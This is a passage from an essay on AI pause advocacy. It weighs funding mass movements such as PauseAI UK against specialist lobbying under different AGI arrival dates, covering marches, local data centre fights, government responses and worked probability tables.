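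All this has cost very little. PauseAI UK spends about £100,000 a year, so the advocate's $500,000 could run it for nearly four years. Until 2026 its money came from PauseAI's international organisation, which could promise support only until the end of June. The British chapter still organised its largest march nearly five months later. Even with its late donation, the international organisation has enough money only until about the end of December. Miller expects PauseAI to survive in some form without funding, but with smaller protests.

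Money for organisers matters more if he is right that attendance depends on how much work they put in. A chapter's crowds could shrink after it lost its two leading staff members, even in a year when public concern was rising. Politicians would then think the movement was weaker than it was.

### Marches with wider aims

At the February march, Fournes told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down", according to Transformer. By the winter the two main groups were marching separately. PauseAI UK marched from the BBC to Downing Street on 21 November to demand a pause. Two weeks later Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug marched the same route to demand state controls on AI and on the growth of data centres. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* listed blocs for climate campaigners, trade unionists, students, anti-racists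 and LGBTQ+ people.

Mills reports only hundreds of people at the march with more causes, even though a wider range of causes might attract more people. This is one comparison between rough counts, and some people may not have wanted to march twice in two weeks, but it does show that a group with one demand can draw as many marchers as a wider coalition.

A narrow demand can also attract people who would stay away from a general protest. On 11 July 2026 a group called Stop the AI Race marched across San Francisco from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's. It asked the head of every major AI company to promise publicly to pause if all the others credibly did the same. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Sloan (2026) admired the elegance of this demand and would not have joined a march against AI in general.

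Irreplaceable had the widest coalition in the United States, but KQED gives no national turnout figure for the group's October walkout. Two dozen people rallied outside OpenAI's office. If all 50 rallies had been that size, the total would have been about 1,200. Others may have been much larger, since it is easier to gather a crowd on a campus at midday than outside an office in the Bayview district. But National Nurses United, one of Irreplaceable's partners, has more than 200,000 members, so a walkout by even 1% of them would have brought out more than 2,000 nurses.

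Leaving work or class on a Tuesday is a bigger commitment than marching on a Saturday. Even so, Irreplaceable has not yet shown that its partners will send their members.

### What governments have done in response

No government has adopted a pause. A House of Commons Library report of 14 October 2026, cited by CiudadCCS, found that Britain still had no law specifically on AI, although ministers had spoken of binding controls on the companies that build the most powerful models.

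PauseAI UK has had a small influence in Parliament. It proposed a debate on AI safety that MPs held in December 2025, and Miller believes three of them used its notes in their speeches. One of the three, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled the group's draft amendment to a cyber security bill. The group also screened a documentary about California's AI bill in Parliament, which Miller said would help to inform MPs and peers. He believed two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff attended.

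PauseAI UK's best claim to have changed a company's behaviour concerns Google DeepMind. In August 2025 it published a letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, that accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. Google had not let the government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have planned to do so anyway, but the letter may have influenced it, because the letter was public, the request was easy to grant, and the company had already promised something similar. If it did, PauseAI UK needed very few people to take part, because it organised politicians rather than crowds.

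By 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Irreplaceable links to the bill on its walkout page, but the walkout cannot have caused it, since the bill came almost seven weeks earlier. The same page quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote on 12 September that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. In February, marchers in London had asked the heads of AI companies to back a pause, which goes further than slowing down. Amodei wrote four days after Coxon resigned, so his own staff probably had more to do with the timing than the marchers did.

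Nationally, the movement has helped put an AI pause on the agenda but has not won a decision. Binding decisions have come from city and county governments, where campaigners are fighting data centers.

### Local campaigns against data centres

The loudest opposition to AI so far has been to new data centres, according to Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026). Residents object to the noise, the water and electricity the centres use, and the effect on their bills. Few residents are trying to prevent human extinction, and their campaigns have succeeded faster than those of people who are.

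In June 2025, officials in Pima County, Arizona, agreed to sell land near Tucson for a very large data centre called Project Blue. Residents packed public meetings to oppose it. On 6 August, seven weeks after the county agreed to the sale, Tucson's city council voted 7 to 0 against annexing the site, a step the developer needed to get city water.

Opposition to data centres extends beyond Tucson. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks it, estimated that local campaigns in the United States blocked data centres worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. Some of those projects might have run into trouble even without the protests.

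These campaigns are quick because the developer needs permission, as with GM crops in Europe, and officials can refuse it in a single vote. A few hundred angry residents also matter a great deal to a city councillor, who may have won by fewer votes than that.

A refusal in one place does little to restrain AI if the company can build elsewhere. After the vote in Tucson, the developer redesigned Project Blue to use much less water and went ahead with plans to build it outside the city limits. Local campaigns would slow the training of new models only if so many places refused that companies ran short of sites with enough power, and companies can also look for sites abroad. These fights could still help campaigners for a pause, because they leave behind residents who know one another and have beaten a large company once. Irreplaceable has only begun to test whether those residents would also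 work for a limit on AI models, which don't threaten anyone's water supply.

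## How an arrival date before 2030 changes the choice

Groups that recruit people to work on AI safety have long worried that their recruits would be ready too late. Leong (2022), in *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, added up the delay for a hypothetical local group. Its founders spend two years developing good programmes and two more expanding, then run the group for five. Members need five years to become capable researchers and do useful research for another five, for a total of nineteen years. Leong concluded that recruiting might already be urgent, even if research was not yet. One commenter replied that if AGI was five years away, the best time to recruit undergraduates had passed.

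Leong used "movement" to mean a community of researchers. A mass movement needs less time, because a volunteer can write to a legislator in the first week. But it still needs a few years to work out what it is doing and expand. Four years from December 2026 is December 2030, which is too late if transformative AI arrives before 2030.

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord asked more generally which work should come early. He pointed out that people see distant dangers poorly, so detailed work done decades ahead may address the wrong problem. Recruiting and fundraising are safer early investments, because a movement can redirect people and money when it learns more. These investments can also grow, and Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

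That advice assumed a long wait. Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, then 26 years away. Growth adds much less over a short period. Forethought puts the historical growth of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good, at 10–25% a year. At 25%, a group becomes about 1.6 times as large in two years, three times in five and 23 times in fourteen.

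### Why early dates may deserve extra weight

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued for giving early arrival dates more attention than their probability suggests. Only the people already available can help if AI arrives soon, whereas a later arrival gives many others time to work on the problem and makes one person's effort today a small part of the total. He assumed that each doubling of total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of success, so extra work matters most when the total is small.

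He compared arrival within 20 years with arrival 20 to 70 years away, using rough estimates from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His first model multiplies three ratios, each comparing the two cases:

- The chance of early arrival, divided by the chance of late arrival: 0.22.
- How well people can aim their work at early arrival, compared with late arrival: 1.5.
- The total work people will do if AI arrives late, divided by the total if it arrives early: 10.

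The product is 3.3, so extra work on early arrival came out about three times as valuable as extra work on later arrival, even though his colleagues thought early arrival less than a quarter as likely.

His second model assumes that work attracts more work, and that this growth continues until AI arrives. It replaces the last two ratios with a comparison of the work already done on each case. The result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work aimed at late arrival is about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two models, and warned that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's could reverse the answer.

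He was writing about safety research, but the difference between his models also applies to politics. The first model better describes briefings, which seldom produce more people who give briefings. A movement whose organisers train other organisers is closer to the second, as long as it keeps growing.

### The timing condition

A policy has to be working before the point of no return. For either route, this means:

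**lead time to a decision + time to put the policy into effect < time to arrival**

The time between adopting a rule and applying it varies a great deal. The Biden administration was collecting reports under its 2023 order within about three months, but the EU could not fine the developers of general-purpose models until about two years after it passed its AI Act. Irreplaceable's plan sets 1 January 2030 as the date for binding rules. If a law passed that day and regulators then needed as long as the EU did, enforcement would begin in January 2032, too late for a deadline in December 2031.

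Nobody knows the arrival date, so an advocate has to estimate how likely each route is to meet the condition at several possible dates. In an invented example, AI reaches the point of no return 2, 5 or 14 years after December 2026. The chance that a movement has its policy in effect by then is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9, respectively. If it does, the policy has a 0.8 chance of holding, because voters defend it. Specialists have a 0.7 chance of winning a policy early, but officials leave and their successors repeal policies. If specialists do win, the chance that their policy still holds at arrival is 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 for the same three dates.

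| Arrival | Movement's policy holds | Persuasion's policy holds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (end of 2028) | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| 5 years (end of 2031) | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| 14 years (end of 2040) | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |

If someone assigns the three dates probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, multiplying each row by its probability and adding the results gives 0.46 for the movement and 0.33 for persuasion. For someone with shorter timelines, who assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the movement scores 0.29 and persuasion 0.46.

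These two people agree about how movements and officials behave, so they choose different routes only because they disagree about the arrival date. The probability of the middle date hardly affects the choice, because the two routes score almost the same there. Moving 0.3 of probability from 2040 to 2028 lowers the movement's score by 0.17 and raises persuasion's by 0.13.

If the middle date keeps its probability of 0.3, the routes tie when the chance of arrival within two years is about 43%. Forecasts have crossed that threshold within a year. In March 2026, Ord's *Broad Timelines* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current presidential term. By November, Kokotajlo gave a similar event a more than 50% chance of happening before 2029. An advocate who followed him would have switched from organisers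 to specialists in those eight months, while one who followed Ege Erdil, at about 20%, would still be paying organisers.

Cotton-Barratt's argument would strengthen the case for persuasion. Under the longer timelines, doubling the weight of the two-year case makes the routes almost equal, and tripling it puts persuasion ahead.

Ord instead concludes from the disagreement among forecasters that most people should plan for a range of arrival dates about as wide as his own. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 years to 100. He sees about a one in five chance that it arrives within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its value. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he says even a 50% loss would be worth accepting for a project with ten times the impact of the alternative. Ord lists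 movement building among the slow projects worth considering, but he does not show that a movement would have close to ten times the impact of a few good lobbyists.

### How strong a policy each route can win

The scores above give every policy equal value. Suppose instead that the movement would win an enforced pause, while the specialists would win a testing rule that gives half as much protection. Under the shorter timelines, persuasion's score falls from 0.46 to 0.23, and the movement leads again with 0.29. The two routes tie when the specialists' policy gives 63% as much protection as the movement's.

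Someone certain that AI will arrive in two years could still prefer the movement, but only if the specialists' testing rule gave less than 29% as much protection as a pause. People who think testing rules do almost nothing to prevent a loss of control may think the ratio is that low, and they would prefer a small chance of a pause to a good chance of a testing rule.

Most of the measures that specialists have won within months were weak, but mass movements can also end up with weak measures. The House's nuclear freeze resolution was weak, and a large coalition might settle for limits on workplace AI. An advocate should compare the policies each route is likely to win, rather than a movement's stated goal with a lobbyist's latest amendment.

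### How AI progress could speed up recruitment

The example assumes that a movement would recruit at the same rate over the two years however fast AI advances. But if AI is advancing fast enough to reach the point of no return by the end of 2028, the public will probably see more alarming events in those years than if that point comes in 2040. Such events can speed up recruitment. In September 2026, one resignation and one frightening estimate from AI researchers brought PauseAI UK tens of thousands of sign-ups within days.

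Recruitment could also speed up by itself. Da Rui and Fournes think many people worry about AI but keep quiet because they assume their view is unpopular. Each person who speaks up makes it easier for others to do the same, so support that looks weak could grow suddenly.

Under the shorter timelines, the movement would be as good a choice as persuasion if its chance of being ready in two years were 0.55 rather than 0.2. September's surge is a reason to put the chance above what slow, steady growth would imply, but not as high as 0.55, since only about a thousand people marched in November and a movement still has to turn attention into votes and a law.

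Rapid progress could also leave the public with less warning. Ord told Wiblin that if AI made five years' progress in one year, society could skip the smaller accidents that usually lead to regulation. Da Rui and Fournes expect AI companies to become harder to oppose as their systems improve, and to use those systems to influence public opinion. Progress could therefore help a movement recruit for a while, then make it much harder for the movement to win anything.

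If AI takes longer to arrive, unemployment might lead some people to join the movement. Ord thinks that by 2035 unemployment could be above 10% and feeling about AI very strong, which might make slowing AI popular with voters. That would also help the specialists, because officials would have their own reasons to listen to them.

### Policies that move the deadline

The arrival date also depends on policy. Suppose that in the two-year case the specialists' policy would delay arrival by three years. If the policy holds, a movement working at the same time would have five years instead of two. The movement's overall chance of success would rise from 0.16 to 0.29, including the cases where the specialists fail and it still has only two years.

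Even someone who believes that only a movement can win a lasting limit has a good reason to fund quick persuasion if it can win a policy that slows AI development, because the delay gives the movement more time. A reporting rule gives a movement no extra time unless officials use the reports to stop something.

A pause may also gain less time than its length suggests. Ord told Wiblin that during a halt, companies could keep accumulating computing power or cluster just below the permitted limit, ready to race when the halt ended. He prefers a moratorium, meaning a ban that stays until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it, because "pause" suggests that development will restart automatically. He also thinks a long ban could become easier to keep as people got used to it and investors stopped betting on its end.

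An international ban would also take time to negotiate and verify. The INF Treaty was signed six years after Reagan first proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not finish destroying them until 1991. Countries can move faster when they don't need inspectors. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed in less than two weeks to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from a distance, and they were building on nearly five years of earlier talks.

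Advocates can shorten a future negotiation by working out how to check compliance before leaders want a treaty. Ord lists physical inspections, matched cuts in computing power and chips that report their location. He recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted proof that the other was giving up nuclear bombers, and that someone eventually thought of sawing the aircraft in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. He thinks people find solutions like this only after long thought, and that many who call checks on AI impossible have spent less than a day on the question.

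If only two years were left, a treaty that needed inspectors would almost certainly come too late, whichever route campaigners took. The realistic hopes would be emergency orders, laws in one or two countries, or an agreement among AI companies.

### When each route needs the other

If da Rui and Fournes are right that a pause needs both a public mandate and agreement among elites, the two routes, treated so far as alternatives, must both succeed. The advocate should then multiply their chances of success to get the chance of a pause, instead of choosing the route with the larger chance.

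In the two-year case, the chance that the movement is ready, the specialists succeed and the policy holds is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.11. Spending that raised the movement's chance of being ready from 0.2 to 0.3 would lift the total to 0.17, while raising the specialists' chance of success from 0.7 to 0.8 would lift it only to 0.13. Because the movement is the part most likely to be missing, a near date now favours spending on the organisers, whereas it favoured spending on the specialists when the two routes were treated as alternatives.

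Ten extra points of readiness might be much harder to gain than ten extra points of persuasion, however, especially with two years left. The "Fable ban" on one of Anthropic's models also showed that not every policy needs both routes. Multiplying makes most sense for a lasting international pause, which would require the largest sacrifices from governments and companies.

### Elections on the calendar

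Some of a movement's opportunities come on fixed dates, so its chances can change sharply within a few weeks. Americans elect a president and a new Congress in November 2028. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, and the prime minister can call one sooner. If an American movement needs until December 2028 to become strong enough to influence elections, it will have missed that year's by a few weeks and will have to wait until 2030 for another chance to change Congress and until 2032 for the presidency.

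In the two-year case, the next president would take office too late to help, but members of Congress seeking votes in November 2028 might still pass a law that summer.

If the arrival date is five years away, the next president will have almost three years to act. If Congress passed a law within the first hundred days, the timing hoped for in Irreplaceable, even a regulator as slow as the EU's could be enforcing it by the spring of 2031. Advocates who expect this date should therefore care a great deal about the 2028 election, and their work on it has to begin in 2027, while candidates are still choosing their positions. Specialists can help write those positions, and organised voters can give candidates a reason to keep them.

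By the end of 2040, Americans will have voted in four more presidential elections. The advocate could lose one, as the nuclear freeze campaign did in 1984, and still have another chance, but close ties to the present administration would help little. Ord advises people who take late arrival dates seriously to be less willing to compromise their values for whoever holds power now.

### The cost of a mistaken date

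A movement can damage itself by committing to a date. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2015 that if work on early arrival grew too large and sounded too confident, it might look silly when the threat did not appear on time, making it harder to draw attention to a later and more likely arrival. Ord thinks this is about to happen. In 2025 Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress runs out of control. They meant it as an illustration, but many news outlets reported it as a prediction. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole subject if the scenario hasn't happened by the end of 2027. He suggests that people who warn about AI could lose much of their influence this way by 2035.

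A wrong forecast would probably do more damage to a mass movement than to a few specialists. An adviser can explain a revised forecast to a minister in ten minutes, but a volunteer who left a job believing the world had two years left may stop coming. Campaigners can reduce this danger by tying their demand to a condition, such as companies proving they can control a system before they build it, and by admitting that AI could arrive before 2030 or much later.

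If people never start a movement because the date seems too near, nobody is embarrassed when they turn out to be wrong, so this mistake is easier to overlook. Ord nearly made it with *The Precipice*, his 2020 book about threats to humanity's survival. He hesitated to write it because he thought AGI might be too close for a book to matter, but he now considers it one of the best things he has done. In 2009, he also co-founded Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to effective charities. It took many years to pass 10,000 members.

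People who expect AI soon can reply that they will work on the near date first and build a movement later if AI has not arrived. Forethought objects that some slow work cannot wait without losing value. The invented example suggests how much. If the movement starts two years late, and its chance of being ready rises in a straight line between the three dates, its score falls like this:

| Arrival | Start now | Start at the end of 2028 |
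|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.16 | 0 |
| 5 years | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 14 years | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Waiting until the end of 2028 does little harm if AI arrives in 2040, because twelve years is still plenty of time, but it does much more harm if AI arrives in 2031. People who expect AI in about five years therefore have the strongest reason to start organising now, and those who expect it much later can wait. The table still understates the harm of waiting, because it ignores the elections of 2028 and 2029, which a movement that started at the end of 2028 would miss or barely reach.

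Fear of regret can distort the choice too. People dread spending years on a project that AI makes pointless, but Ord told Wiblin that feeling like a "chump" afterwards does not show the decision was wrong. The same applies to someone who hurries to pass a modest rule before 2028 and then sees nothing happen for a decade.

### What is worth doing on all three dates

Small groups of voters who lobby their own legislators are worth organizing whichever arrival date is right. They can get a meeting within weeks, which is soon enough for a 2028 deadline. If AI arrives later, the same people can recruit others and remind the next legislator what the last one promised. The work is also easy to start, because groups such as PauseAI UK can begin with people who have already signed up.

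A trained organiser can find work for newcomers after a trigger event such as an accident, whether it happens in 2027 or 2037, as long as the group survives until then. With two years left, it makes more sense to train people who already volunteer than to found groups in new cities.

Specialists can draft emergency orders and treaty terms, and work out how inspectors would check compliance. If a frightening model appears next year, officials will need text they can use within days, as they did in 2023. If it appears in 2035, negotiators will have better methods to start from. Drafts that cover chips and data centres will last longer than drafts that name a particular model, because models soon go out of date.

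A law requiring a license to train more capable models would also help whatever the arrival date, if legislators passed it in time, because even a movement that was still small in 2028 could campaign against the approval of a single license.

Ord would add a campaign to change what AI researchers are willing to build. He argues that scientists could probably clone people, but hardly anyone tries, mainly because researchers came to think it wrong rather than because inspectors watch every laboratory. He would like a similar norm against training AI to reason in ways that people cannot read. Leading companies already seem reluctant to do this, and the norm would become harder to break the longer it lasted. It could spread quickly because only a few thousand people need to accept it at first. But it would not stop anyone who rejected it, and a company that saw a large enough advantage could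 break it in secret.

Few organisations can do all of this well. Ord recommends that each person or group specialise in the arrival dates it is best placed to work on, while funders make sure that someone is working on every plausible date. The advocate with $500,000 therefore needs to find out what other donors already pay for. If most of them fund briefings for a 2028 deadline, another briefing will probably add less than the first local organiser in a district whose legislator has never heard from a voter about AI.
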